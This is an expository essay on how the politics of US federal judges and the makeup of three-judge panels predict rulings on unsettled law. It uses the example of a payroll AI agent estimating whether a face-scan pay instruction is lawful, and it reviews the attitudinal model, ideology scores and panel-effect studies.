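# Judges' Politics and Panel Composition in Forecasting How Unsettled Law Will Be Resolved

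## Who decides an unsettled legal question, and why an AI system might need to forecast the answer

In the United States, the president appoints federal judges, and that president's party helps predict how a judge will vote in some kinds of cases. Political scientists and legal scholars have spent decades measuring this pattern, mostly in the Supreme Court and in the federal courts of appeals, where three judges chosen at random decide nearly every case. Their findings have recently become relevant to AI because some legal scholars want AI systems that act on people's behalf to refuse illegal instructions. Where the law is unclear, such a system needs to estimate how the courts would rule, and it can either consider or ignore who the judges are.

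Suppose a call centre in Tennessee pays its staff the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Before each shift, workers must verify their identity on their own phones by opening an app, scanning their faces and waiting for a code, which takes about four minutes. The company runs its payroll through an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks largely on its own, and a manager instructs the agent to start the paid clock only when the code arrives. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal statute on minimum pay and overtime, requires pay for working time. If the four minutes are work, five shifts paid as 35 hours total 35 hours and 20 minutes. The weekly wage of $253.75 then comes to about $7.18 an hour, and the company is breaking the law. If the check merely comes before work, like the walk in from the car park, the company is complying with the law. Suppose also that neither the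 Supreme Court nor the court of appeals that covers Tennessee has decided whether such a check is work.

### From one judge to nine

A worker sues in federal court. The country's 94 federal districts are grouped into 12 regional circuits, each with its own court of appeals, according to the judiciary's public guide at U.S. Courts. A thirteenth court of appeals, the Federal Circuit, takes patent appeals and other specialised cases from the whole country. Tennessee is in the Sixth Circuit, along with Kentucky, Michigan and Ohio.

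One district judge hears the case first. The district court assigns each case under its own rules, usually by some kind of random draw. Presidents appoint district judges for life, with the Senate's confirmation. The same is true of judges on the courts of appeals, as USInfo's *Courts of Appeals* explains, and of Supreme Court justices.

If the district judge finds for the worker, the ruling binds the company and the worker, but it is not binding precedent for anyone else. The Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a district judge's decision does not bind even the same judge in a different case. The question would still be open for a second call centre across the street with the same app and the same four minutes.

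The company appeals, as the losing side usually may. A panel of three judges on the court of appeals reviews the trial record to decide whether the trial judge got the law right, and takes no new evidence. The governing statute, reprinted in University of Iowa's *Courts of Appeal (Sections 41, 46)*, normally requires at least two of the three to be members of that court, so the third may be a visiting judge. Staff in the office of the clerk or the circuit executive form the panels and assign cases to them at random, and the judges play no part. Each circuit has its own rules on when the names become public, so lawyers may have to write a brief without knowing which judges will read it. Judges decide more than 80 percent of federal appeals on the written briefs alone.

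The panel votes 3–0 or 2–1, and a judge in the minority can write a dissent, an opinion that explains the disagreement and has no legal force. Dissents are uncommon. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec (2026), in *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge*, assembled a database of every published opinion of the courts of appeals from 1892 to 2025 and found a dissent in roughly 8 percent of the cases with three identifiable judges.

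The panel's answer sets precedent only if its opinion is labeled "published." An "unpublished" opinion resolves the dispute between the parties but is not supposed to carry weight as precedent. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec point out that these labels are misleading, since both kinds of opinion now appear online. They could match only about 285,000 of the roughly 2.4 million appellate cases on file since 1971, or around one in eight, to a published opinion. The face-scan case could therefore go through a full appeal, end in an unpublished opinion, and leave the law of the circuit as uncertain as before.

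If the panel does publish, its ruling binds every federal district judge in the circuit's four states, as well as later panels of the Sixth Circuit. A court of appeals follows its own past decisions unless it has a good reason to overturn them, and mere disagreement is not one, according to Georgetown Law's handout *Which Court is Binding* (2025). In practice, the full court usually has to do this, rather than another three-judge panel. The ruling does not bind other circuits or Tennessee's state courts, a separate system in which the worker could also have brought her claim.

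Rehearing by the full court is called en banc review. A majority of the circuit's judges in regular active service must vote for it, and in most circuits all of them then sit. The Ninth Circuit, which is very large, uses a smaller group and is the only circuit where lots play a role at this stage. Elsewhere, the bench consists of the judges appointed by past presidents who have not left or taken senior status, a form of semi-retirement, though a senior judge from the original panel may also sit. Rehearing en banc "is not favored" under Rule 40 of the *Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2024), and it is rare. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec found more than three judges in only 1.8 percent of the published cases. An en banc ruling binds the circuit's district judges and its future panels, and it can overrule an earlier panel.

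The Supreme Court is the final level of review. All nine justices normally take part in every case it hears, and they choose most of those cases. Their reading of a federal statute binds every court in the country, including state courts. According to U.S. Courts, the courts of appeals handle more than 50,000 cases a year, the losing side asks the Supreme Court to review ten percent or fewer of their decisions, and the Court hears argument in fewer than 100 cases. If the face-scan dispute is appealed, the final decision will most likely come from three appeals court judges whose names nobody knew when the payroll ran.

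### When law counts as unsettled

A legal question is unsettled when no controlling statute or precedent clearly answers it at the place and time of the act. If the manager had told the agent to pay $6 an hour to staff covered by the minimum wage, the question would be settled. The statute sets a higher minimum, and it is hard to imagine a federal judge of either party holding otherwise. The face scan is unsettled because the statute requires pay for work but does not make clear whether the scan counts as work, and no court with authority over Tennessee has decided the question. A lawyer for the staff would stress that the company requires the scan and that nobody can start without it. The company's lawyer would answer that getting through the gate is not the work the staff are hired to do.

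"Where" and "when" both matter in that definition. Suppose the Ninth Circuit published an opinion last year holding that scans of this kind are work. The question would then be settled in Arizona but still open in Tennessee. A judge in the Sixth Circuit, which includes Tennessee, could find the opinion persuasive but would not have to follow it. *The Intercircuit Exclusionary Rule*, a Yale Law Journal piece on evidence that police seize in one circuit and prosecutors use in another, gives the general rule that a federal court should follow precedent from the courts above it and interpret the law independently when no precedent binds it. If the Sixth Circuit rules next spring, the question will be settled in Tennessee from then on, but the ruling will come too late to help with this Friday's wages.

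Doubt about facts is different from doubt about the law. If the company has never timed the scan, and it might take forty seconds or ten minutes, timing it would settle the question.

### An agent that refuses to break the law

In *Law-Following AI* (Fordham Law Review, 2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. A law-following AI refuses to take illegal actions even when instructed to. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which avoids breaking the law only to the extent that getting caught would hurt its principal (the person or organisation giving the orders). They expect the agent to read the statutes and cases itself, keep up with changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases, rather than rely on engineers to translate statutes into code one by one. They are unsure which laws such an agent should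 have to follow, but give much higher priority to the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs) than to niche areas. They are also open to letting the agent run some legal risk. They think their case is strongest for agents that wield government power, and are uncertain about other settings. A private employer's payroll is therefore not their main concern, though it raises the same difficulty with far less at stake than an unlawful military order.

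*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) places the idea in a wider field that tries to use legal rules and methods to guide how AI systems behave. One approach it describes is to have a system follow the rules that would apply to a human in its position, whether or not the law imposes any duty on the system. Under that approach, the payroll agent would work out what a human payroll clerk could lawfully do. The paper leaves open whose law should count, and the candidates include the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. Because the staff are in Tennessee and the servers are in Oregon, the choice could determine which circuit's precedents the agent has to read.

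Whichever law is at issue, the agent must run the payroll or refuse on payday, before any court has ruled. Federal courts decide disputes between parties and do not give advice on request, so usually somebody acts first and a judge reviews the action afterwards, often years later. If the agent refused every doubtful instruction, it would refuse some lawful ones. O'Keefe and colleagues think it should consult a human lawyer in some situations, but that doing so for every legal question would make the agent much less efficient and the proposal much less attractive. The agent therefore needs a working estimate of whether an instruction is lawful before it acts.

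O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two ways an AI agent could answer an unsettled legal question, without committing themselves to either. The agent could rely on its own reading of the legal materials. They worry that it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it, and they add that the law may sometimes be indeterminate rather than just hard to make out. Or the agent could act on a prediction of how a court would likely decide. They find this option more intuitively appealing because it ties the agent to human officials who already have authority to interpret the law, though they also list problems with it. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), the record of a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, treats "judgment prediction" as a crucial task for such agents and describes it as predicting what "some court(s)" will do, without specifying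 which court or which of its judges.

### Two kinds of forecast

A judge-blind forecast uses legal materials and facts, but no information about the judges, to estimate how courts would rule. For the face scan, it would use the statute's text, the Supreme Court's decisions about what counts as work, rulings from other circuits on similar practices, and details such as how long the scan takes and who requires it. Suppose the forecast is a 55 percent chance that a court would order the company to pay.

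A judge-weighted forecast uses all of that plus the identity or politics of the likely judges. The simplest addition is the appointing party, the party of the president who appointed each judge, which researchers use as a rough proxy for the judge's ideology. With that information, the 55 percent might become 65 or 45, or stay about the same. These numbers are illustrative. How far a real forecast should move depends on how strongly judges' politics and panel composition affect outcomes, which researchers have measured.

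Some documents provide both legal material and information about the judges. Both forecasts can use the reasoning and result of the imagined Ninth Circuit opinion on face scans, but only the judge-weighted forecast should use the fact that Democratic presidents appointed two of the three judges who decided the case.

The information about judges that a forecaster can use also changes as a case proceeds. On payday the agent could know the current list of Sixth Circuit judges, but not who will retire before an appeal arrives or whom the president will appoint instead. Once the worker files suit, the agent can learn the name of the district judge. It can learn the names of the three panel judges only later, and if the full court rehears the case, the list of active judges matters again. Researchers who study votes in decided cases know every judge's name from the start.

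Most of those decided cases come from US federal courts, where scholars can use Harold Spaeth's Supreme Court database, begun in the 1980s, and Donald Songer's sample of about 23,000 published appellate opinions from 1925 to 2002. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec have extended the appellate coverage to some 440,000 opinions, and the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research agency, keeps public biographical records that show which president appointed each federal judge. Many American state judges are elected, and judges in other countries are chosen in other ways, so a finding about presidential appointees in the Sixth Circuit may not hold for a state court in Nashville or a court in Munich.

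## The attitudinal model and the measurement of a judge's ideology

Political scientists have built their main theories of judging around the reasons Democratic and Republican appointees might vote differently. The best known is the attitudinal model of Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, who also built the Supreme Court database. It holds that Supreme Court justices vote according to their own policy preferences as applied to the facts of a case. Segal and Spaeth set out the model in a 1993 book and again, with answers to their critics, in *The Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model Revisited* (2002). A year later they debated the second book with four more critics in a newsletter for scholars of courts, in the issue that opens with Wahlbeck (2003), *A Letter from the Section Chair*. One of the four, Howard Gillman, quotes the book's most famous line, in which Segal and Spaeth write that "Rehnquist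 votes the way he does because he is extremely conservative" and that Thurgood Marshall voted as he did because he was extremely liberal.

### Three accounts of a vote

Suppose the face-scan dispute reached the Supreme Court. The textbook chapter *Decision Making* describes the legal model as the earliest of the three main models. Under that model, a justice is a neutral arbiter who would apply precedent, the statute's plain meaning and the legislators' intent. Under the attitudinal model, she would look at the facts of the scan and vote according to her views on business and labour. She would still cite the statute and earlier cases in her opinion, but they would not have changed her vote.

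The strategic model starts from the same preferences but adds that justices take account of other people who can frustrate them. Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Politics and the Legal System*, illustrate it with a black woman who claims that her employer refused to promote her because of her race and sex. Suppose the median justice, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side, prefers a reading of the civil rights statute that Congress would not accept. Under the attitudinal model, the Court adopts that reading anyway. Under the strategic model, the justices expect Congress to respond with a new statute, so they choose the reading closest to their preference that the committees in charge would leave alone.

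Justices seem to act more strategically when they write opinions than when they vote. Stefanie Lindquist, another of the 2003 critics, accepts Segal and Spaeth's finding that the threat of a response from Congress does not change the justices' votes, but she finds convincing evidence that they act strategically when writing opinions.

Scholars disagree more about the role of law. *Attitudes About Attitudes*, a review of the 2002 book, describes little dialogue between law professors, who believe that the Constitution and other laws constrain the Court, and political scientists, most of whom do not. Part of the dispute is over how to define the legal model. Gillman objects that Segal and Spaeth refute a version that no reasonable person believes, in which the Court merely follows established principles. Segal and Spaeth reply that they never required proof that law determines decisions, only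 that it significantly influences them, and that systematic evidence even for that is lacking.

Gillman's test is whether a judge acts on a good-faith understanding of the law. Ideology could shape that understanding without making it insincere. Segal and Spaeth answer that people are good at convincing themselves that the law requires what they already want, and that a theory about good faith predicts nothing. They call themselves agnostic about whether the justices are sincere. Votes alone cannot show whether a justice is sincere, because one who wants to keep labour costs down and one who sincerely reads labour statutes narrowly would both vote for the call centre.

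Lee Epstein's introduction to the exchange restates Segal and Spaeth's model as applying to judges who are free to vote on their preferences because they lack political or electoral accountability, have no ambition for higher office, and sit on a court of last resort that controls its own agenda. Epstein concludes that among American judges only Supreme Court justices meet all of these conditions. A Sixth Circuit judge also has life tenure, but she may hope for promotion to the Supreme Court, that court can reverse her decisions, and she cannot choose which appeals she hears. Segal and Spaeth agree that the model does not fully apply to lower courts, though they think it has important implications there.

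The Court's control of its docket also limits what the justices' votes can show. Herbert Kritzer, a third critic, points out that the Court takes the cases it does precisely because precedent, plain meaning and intent fail to give clear answers. A strong link between ideology and votes in those cases does not show that the justices would split when the law is clear, as it is when an employer pays $6 an hour, less than the federal minimum wage.

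### Measuring attitudes without counting votes

To test the attitudinal model, a researcher needs to measure a justice's attitudes using something other than the votes the model is supposed to explain. Early studies often inferred attitudes from those same votes. But a justice's conservatism cannot explain her votes for employers if she was classified as conservative because of them.

In 1989, Segal and Albert Cover found a way around this circularity. They collected newspaper editorials about each nominee from before the Senate's confirmation vote, when the nominee had not yet voted on the Court. They used two papers with liberal editorial pages, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and two with conservative ones, the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Los Angeles Times*. They then coded each paragraph as liberal, moderate, conservative or not applicable. A paragraph counted as liberal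 if, for example, it credited the nominee with support for criminal defendants' rights or for racial minorities in equality cases. The score is

(L − C) / (L + M + C)

where L, M and C are the numbers of liberal, moderate and conservative paragraphs. It runs from −1, when every applicable paragraph is conservative, to +1, when every one is liberal. A nominee with six liberal, two moderate and two conservative paragraphs scores 0.4.

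For justices appointed between 1953 and 1988, Segal and Cover found a correlation of .80 between this score and the share of civil liberties cases in which the justice took the liberal side. These cases cover subjects such as criminal procedure, civil rights, free speech and privacy. Segal, Epstein and colleagues (1995), in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices Revisited*, added the two justices whom George H. W. Bush appointed and eleven whom Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman appointed. They also added economic cases, a group that includes disputes between employees and employers and so would include the face scan. They found these correlations:

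| Justices appointed by | Civil liberties cases | Economic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt and Truman | .47 | .31 |
| Eisenhower to George H. W. Bush | .80 | .61 |
| All of these presidents | .69 | .56 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation among justices that the score accounts for. For the later group, that share is 64 percent in civil liberties cases and 37 percent in economic cases. For the Roosevelt and Truman appointees, it is about 10 percent in economic cases.

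These figures compare whole careers, so they are less useful for predicting a single vote than a correlation of .80 might suggest. William Brennan had a perfect liberal score and still took the conservative side in about a fifth of his civil liberties cases. Antonin Scalia, at the other extreme, took the liberal side in 30 percent of his. The two differed less in economic cases, where Scalia took the liberal side 44.5 percent of the time and Brennan 70.5 percent, although they heard partly different cases. A forecaster who knew only that Scalia would vote on an economic case would have had little reason to predict his vote with confidence.

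Two men account for much of the weakness in the results for the earlier justices. Based on newspaper editorials about them, the statistical model predicted that William Douglas would take the liberal side in 54 percent of civil liberties cases and Robert Jackson in 66 percent, but the actual figures were 88 and 40 percent. Jackson's perfect liberal score came largely from two editorial statements about his loyalty to Roosevelt's New Deal. Because the group has only eleven justices, leaving out Jackson alone raises the correlation between scores and votes in economic cases from .31 to .57.

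An earlier draft, Segal, Epstein and colleagues (1994), *Ideological Values and the Votes of Justices Revisited*, suggests that the measure, rather than the theory, may be at fault for these justices. Each newspaper ran fewer than one editorial per nominee on average, compared with more than two for later nominees, even excluding the much-discussed Clarence Thomas. Editorial writers in the 1930s and 1940s also wrote mostly about the economy and rarely about civil liberties. This second explanation is only partly convincing, because editorials about economic policy should predict economic votes best, yet the correlation was lower for economic votes than for civil liberties votes. The draft also notes other possible causes, such as a changing mix of cases and the decline of a habit of consensus on the Court.

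### Which cases count, and what makes a vote liberal

Gillman objects that the main evidence in Segal and Spaeth's 2002 book, a correlation of .76, comes only from civil liberties cases, where one would expect ideology to matter most. When Segal and Spaeth reran the analysis on all of the Court's decisions since 1953, the correlation went from .758 to .757.

This answers the charge that they had picked convenient cases. Ideology may still matter less in some fields than in others, because a justice's average over all her cases can track her ideology closely even if her votes in some fields do not. Cameron and Park (2009), in *How Will They Vote?*, cite several statistical studies in which the newspaper scores predicted votes outside civil liberties relatively poorly. They tried several other measures, and none predicted votes well in tax cases.

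Gillman and Lindquist also found results in the book's tables that were awkward for the attitudinal model. Brennan voted to strike down 4 of the 11 liberal statutes he considered. Nearly all the justices of the Rehnquist Court supported federal agencies at least half the time, whether the agency's action was liberal or conservative. Between 1986 and 1991, Marshall joined nine of Scalia's separate opinions, though the two were at opposite ideological ends of the Court.

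All of these results depend on someone deciding which side of a case is liberal. In most civil liberties cases, the 1995 study counted a vote for the person claiming a right as liberal. It made exceptions for challenges to affirmative action and for owners' claims that the government has taken their property, since conservatives usually favour those claims. The exceptions are sensible, but they show that the coder needs to know the politics of an issue before labelling the vote.

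The fiercest dispute is over *Bush v. Gore*, the 2000 decision that ended the recount of Florida's presidential votes. The majority relied on a broad equal protection claim, which would normally count as liberal, but the Republican candidate won. Spaeth coded the decision as conservative. According to Gillman, Spaeth admitted at a conference that he had no rule for choosing between the legal issue and the identity of the winner, and that the choice was "ad hoc". Segal and Spaeth reply that the coding of decisions' direction was 98.6 percent reliable for the Warren Court and 99.5 percent for the Burger Court, and that users can change any label they dislike. Labels this consistent could still be wrong, or biased by the coder's knowledge of how the justices voted. Gillman suggests coding cases before the justices reveal their positions, which would remove that source of bias.

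Even a correct label doesn't show which rule the Court adopted. James Spriggs, the fourth critic, argues that justices care more about the rule in an opinion than about who wins, because other people have to follow the rule. If the call centre won, the Court might have held that four minutes is too short to count, or that checking a worker's identity is never work. The database would record a vote for either holding in the same way. But a payroll agent at another company, where the scan takes ten minutes, might have to pay workers for that time under the first ruling and not under the second. Segal and Spaeth concede that their measure loses some information, but they cite research in which the ideological content of opinions closely tracks the justices' votes.

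### Facts, precedent and doctrine

Law & Liberty's *How Much Judicial Politicization is There?* sums up the 2002 book as finding that the justices' political opinions accounted for 70 percent of decisions. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a coin flip would call half of all two-sided cases correctly, and always picking the more common outcome would do better than that. Segal and Spaeth also used measures of the facts in search-and-seizure cases, which concern whether a police search was lawful. As Kritzer stresses, the attitudinal model combines a justice's attitudes with key facts of the case, so attitudes alone should not get all the credit. In a separate exercise on the death penalty, Segal and Spaeth correctly predicted who would be in the majority and who would dissent in 19 of 23 cases.

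How much this counts as evidence against the influence of law depends on whether the facts of a case represent law or attitudes. In *Predicting Supreme Court Cases Probabilistically* (1984, online 2014), Segal explained the Court's search-and-seizure decisions from 1962 to 1981 with facts such as the prior justification for the search and how intrusive it was. He called this a legal model. In the later books, he and Spaeth argue that the same facts could just as easily reflect attitudes, since a justice who distrusts the police may object more to a search of a bedroom than of a car. The label hardly matters to a forecaster, because the facts help predict the outcome either way and a judge-blind forecast can use them.

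A sharper test of the attitudinal model is whether a justice who dissented from a precedent accepts it when the same issue returns. She presumably dislikes the precedent, so if she accepts it, it has influenced her vote, and if she keeps voting against it, she is following her preferences. Justices who helped to make the precedent presumably like it, so their later votes for it don't show whether it influenced them. Spaeth and Segal, in *Majority Rule or Minority Will* (1999), conclude from this kind of evidence that precedent hardly ever influences the justices, apart from a low level of influence in the least salient cases.

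The test is clever, but precedent could affect more than a dissenter's later vote. Knight and Epstein's *The Norm of Stare Decisis* (1996) describes respect for precedent as a norm that justices take into account when they choose a rule. A justice who would like to abolish a doctrine might narrow it instead, and a count of votes would miss the difference. *The US Supreme Court's Incorporation and Interpretation of Precedent* found that strongly negative treatment of a precedent depended partly on its legal relevance and on how the Court had treated it before, which contradicts the attitudinal model's prediction. Spaeth and Segal also studied justices, who can overrule their own court's precedents, whereas a Sixth Circuit judge who ignored a Supreme Court precedent on working time would risk reversal.

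Kritzer and Mark Richards looked for the influence of law differently. They argue that the Court sometimes adopts a new framework for an area of law, and that different facts should then start to matter. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Court relaxed its rules on tips from police informants. Until then, the police had to show separately how the informant knew what he claimed and why they believed him. Afterwards, a judge could weigh all the circumstances together. Kritzer reports that before *Gates*, a lower court's finding that the police had probable cause for a search had no measurable influence on the justices' votes. After *Gates*, it made them significantly more likely to uphold the search. The place of the search, which had mattered a lot, came to matter much less.

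Segal and Spaeth answer that the Court had simply become more conservative, and they suggest that "attitudinal regime" would be as good a name for the change. Sandra Day O'Connor had replaced Potter Stewart in 1981, and in her first two terms she cast one liberal vote in a search case. The differences Kritzer found held up when he looked only at justices who were on the Court in 1983–84. That makes turnover a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because O'Connor had heard few cases before the change.

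Segal and Spaeth propose a better test, which looks at justices who opposed the new framework. If law influences these justices, the factor that the framework emphasises should begin to affect their votes only once the Court has adopted the framework. If they vote on preference alone, that factor should never affect their votes. This test has the same logic as the one with dissenters and precedent, and it would distinguish the two explanations, which Kritzer and Richards's results cannot do.

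Lindquist thinks it is better to ask when attitudes matter less than to ask whether law or attitudes prevail. She and David Klein studied cases that reached the Supreme Court after the courts of appeals had disagreed. Lindquist reports that most of the conservative justices voted significantly more liberally in these cases than in others, and that the circuits' legal deliberations influenced many of the justices. Attitudes still had some effect. The face scan case would become one of this kind if the Sixth Circuit disagreed with the imagined Ninth Circuit ruling.

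### Scores built from votes

A newspaper score stays the same for a justice's whole career, but some justices change. Harry Blackmun, whom Richard Nixon appointed in 1970, began as one of the Court's most conservative members and ended as one of its most consistent liberals. To track such changes, Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn returned in 2002 to measuring ideology from votes. Their method places justices close together if they tend to vote together, and Epstein and colleagues call it a "company you keep" measure.

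Martin and Quinn used an item-response model, a type of statistical model that also serves to score exams. An exam model estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from nothing but the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the justices take the place of the students and the cases take the place of the questions. In its simplest form, the model is

Pr(justice j votes to reverse in case k) = Φ(αₖ + βₖθⱼₜ)

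θⱼₜ is the position of justice j in term t on a line from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive). αₖ measures how strongly case k inclines every justice toward reversing the lower court, and βₖ measures how sharply, and in which direction, the case divides liberals from conservatives. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If α is 0 and β is 1, a justice at +1 votes to reverse with probability .84, and a justice at −1 with probability .16. If β is 0, ideology does not affect the probability.

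A second equation, called a random walk, lets the justices move:

θⱼₜ ~ Normal(θⱼ,ₜ₋₁, Δ)

Before it includes this term's votes, the model's estimate of a justice's position is her position last term, and Δ is the variance of the possible change from there. The researcher has to choose a value of Δ between one near zero, which keeps her score almost constant throughout her career, and one so large that her score can swing with each term's votes.

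The resulting scores often describe the Court better than the newspaper scores do. For the 2007 term, both methods identify the same four justices as the most conservative. But the newspaper scores put John Paul Stevens in the middle of the Court, although his voting record was its most liberal. The Martin-Quinn scores put Anthony Kennedy there, whose vote was by all accounts pivotal. The method also avoids much of the dispute over coding because it requires data on who voted with whom, not on which outcome was liberal. Cameron and Park built vote-based scores for six areas of law partly because critics had called the database's "liberal" label somewhat arbitrary.

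Measuring ideology from votes brings back the circularity. A researcher could score the justices on every case except those about free speech, then use the scores to explain their votes on speech. Epstein and colleagues point out that this removes the direct circularity but does not show that ideology caused the other votes. It shows only that whatever influences a justice in other cases also influences her in speech cases. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to prove that ideology drives votes, but a forecaster can still use the scores as long as they are based on votes cast before the ones she wants to predict.

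Unanimous decisions are a problem for the attitudinal model, because the Court often decides 9–0 even though its members' politics differ widely. The standard attitudinal explanation is that some cases lie so far to one side that every justice, liberal or conservative, prefers the same result. Kritzer, who has looked at unanimous cases, finds this very hard to accept and suspects that law accounts for at least some of them. Segal and Spaeth stand by their explanation but say they do not know whether something else also contributes.

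The item-response formula shows why this is hard to resolve. If α is 3 and β is 1, a justice at +1 is almost certain to reverse, and a justice at −1 has a .98 probability of reversing. The large α could mean that the statute plainly requires reversal or that the lower court's result went against every justice's preferences. The votes look the same in both cases, and a unanimous case adds almost nothing to the estimates of where the justices fall on the line.

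A unanimous opinion may also hide disagreement. Scholars have long said that justices in the nineteenth century and into the twentieth disagreed in private but presented a united front. Epstein, Segal and Spaeth (2001), in *The Norm of Consensus on the U.S. Supreme Court*, note that this account lacked systematic evidence. If the account is true, some unanimous votes from that period reflect neither clear law nor shared preferences.

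### Scores for judges below the Supreme Court

Neither kind of score transfers easily to the Sixth Circuit. The major newspapers mostly ignore nominees to lower courts. Scores based on votes need judges who often sit together and often disagree, but appeals judges sit in changing panels of three and seldom dissent.

The appointing party avoids both problems, and two researchers with the same list of judges will always code it the same way. It also predicts votes to some extent. Epstein and colleagues report that Supreme Court justices appointed by Republicans since 1937 voted conservatively more often than Democratic appointees in all eleven subject areas that one study examined. The gap averaged 20 percentage points in union, civil rights and due process cases, and 7 to 10 points in areas such as privacy and taxation. In the courts of appeals, too, party predicts votes in some areas of law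 and hardly at all in others.

The appointing president's party is a crude proxy for a judge's ideology because presidents of the same party differ, and because they do not always choose judges for their ideology. On one measure of economic liberalism, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was closer to the Republican Richard Nixon than to fellow Democrat Lyndon Johnson. Dwight Eisenhower chose Earl Warren in return for help in his campaign. Judging by Eisenhower's ideology, about half of Warren's votes should have been liberal, but about three quarters were.

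Under a custom called senatorial courtesy, a senator from the president's party also has considerable influence over who fills a judgeship in the senator's home state. In 2001, Giles, Hettinger and Peppers built this custom into an ideology score for appeals judges. They started from NOMINATE scores, which place members of Congress and presidents on a common left-right scale based on their votes or positions on bills. If only one home-state senator belongs to the president's party, the judge gets that senator's score. If both do, the judge gets the average of their scores, and if neither does, the president's score.

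Suppose a Republican president fills a Tennessee seat on the Sixth Circuit, and the state's two senators are Republicans who score 0.5 and 0.7. The new judge's score is their average, 0.6. If a Democratic president had filled the seat, the judge would have received that president's score. If the same president appoints two judges from Tennessee while the same senators serve, both judges get the same score, however different they are, because the score measures the people who chose them.

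The Judicial Common Space extends this idea by converting the Supreme Court's Martin-Quinn scores to the same scale. Researchers can then compare an appeals judge with the justices who might reverse her, or the Court with the Congress that might overrule it. The strategic model requires these comparisons because its predictions depend on how far apart the two sides are.

Combining sources can improve estimates of a justice's ideology. Cameron and Park merged each Supreme Court nominee's newspaper score with the best available NOMINATE score, which for nominees from the courts of appeals was usually the Giles-Hettinger-Peppers score. On the NOMINATE scale, O'Connor scored 0.07, close to the middle, based on editorials alone, 0.39 on the combined measure, and 0.29 based on her first-year votes. The combined measure accounted for 77 percent of the variation in justices' average Martin-Quinn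 scores over their first five years for nominees confirmed after about 1957, but it did much worse for earlier nominees. Cameron and Park suggest that modern presidents may have become better at choosing people whose votes they can predict.

Bonica and Woodruff (2016) estimated the ideology of state supreme court justices from the justices' campaign contribution records. These estimates would be useful if the call-centre worker sued in Tennessee's state courts, whose judges are not appointed by a president. Because the method needs records of political giving, it is unlikely to work for top courts in much of the world.

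Kevin Cope's expert-sourced scores (2026) are based on lawyers' assessments of individual judges. They can reflect differences that a score based on the appointing president and senators misses, such as when a Republican appointee often sides with workers. But lawyers base their opinions of a judge partly on her rulings, so these scores are better suited to forecasting her next vote than to proving that ideology caused her earlier ones.

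## How the makeup of a three-judge panel changes votes and outcomes

In June 2007, a Fourth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 that the government could not hold a legal U.S. resident indefinitely in military detention as a suspected enemy combatant. Bill Clinton had appointed the two judges in the majority, and George W. Bush had appointed the dissenter. Kastellec (2011), in *Panel Composition and Voting on the U.S. Courts of Appeals over Time*, notes that the circuit was then evenly split between the parties' appointees, so another panel might plausibly have ruled for the government. Two months later, the full court voted to vacate the decision and rehear the case.

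A single case cannot show that politics changed a judge's vote, because judges also disagree about the law. Researchers therefore compare thousands of votes, and most sort judges by the appointing president's party rather than by a finer ideology score. If clerks send appeals to panels at random, Democratic and Republican appointees in the same circuit and year hear much the same mix of strong and weak claims, so a lasting difference in their votes must come from the judges.

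### A judge's own party and her colleagues' party

The party effect is the difference between the votes of Democratic and Republican appointees. The panel effect is the change in a judge's vote that comes from who her two colleagues are. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, measured both. This table gives the percentage of votes they coded as liberal, in the areas of law where the two parties' appointees differed:

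| | Two Republican colleagues | One of each | Two Democratic colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican appointee | 30 | 35 | 44 |
| Democratic appointee | 45 | 51 | 63 |

The party effect is the gap between the two numbers in a column, where the colleagues' parties are the same. It is 16 points when the judge sits with one colleague from each party. The panel effect is the change across a row, where the judge's own party is the same. When two Democratic colleagues replace two Republican ones, the share of liberal votes rises by 18 points for a Democratic appointee and by 14 for a Republican appointee. A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees casts liberal votes at almost the same rate as a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees.

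The largest gap in the table, from 30 to 63, is between judges on RRR panels and judges on DDD panels. It combines both effects, so it overstates the difference between a Republican appointee and a Democratic appointee with the same colleagues.

In 1997, the law professor Richard Revesz reported a similar pattern in industry challenges to Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules in the D.C. Circuit. Sunstein and colleagues report that in his data, panels with a Republican majority reversed the agency more than half the time, and panels with a Democratic majority less than 15 percent of the time. Revesz concluded that the ideology of the other two judges on a panel predicted a judge's vote better than the judge's own ideology did. Sunstein and colleagues, who covered more subjects and circuits, claim only that it predicts the vote at least as well.

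### Where the effects appeared and where they did not

Sunstein and colleagues collected 4,958 published panel decisions, with 14,874 votes, in subjects where they expected Democratic and Republican appointees to disagree. Most of the cases date from 1995 to 2002, though some go back to the 1970s. In most subjects, they counted a vote as for the plaintiff if the judge would have granted any relief. This rule is easy to apply, but it treats a vote to revive one minor claim the same as a vote to give the plaintiff everything.

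They tested three hypotheses. They expected a judge's party to predict her vote. They also expected a judge to follow her party's usual line less often when she sat with two appointees of the other party, which they call ideological dampening, and more often when she sat with two from her own, which they call amplification. The percentages of panel decisions that favoured the liberal side were:

| Liberal outcome | RRR | DRR | DDR | DDD |
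|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan upheld | 37 | 50 | 83 | 85 |
| Sex discrimination plaintiff wins | 31 | 38 | 49 | 75 |
| Disability discrimination plaintiff wins | 18 | 27 | 47 | 50 |
| EPA rule survives an industry challenge | 27 | 55 | 62 | 72 |
| Pro-choice result in an abortion case | 53 | 51 | 62 | 78 |
| Relief for a defendant in a death penalty case | 18 | 22 | 38 | 33 |
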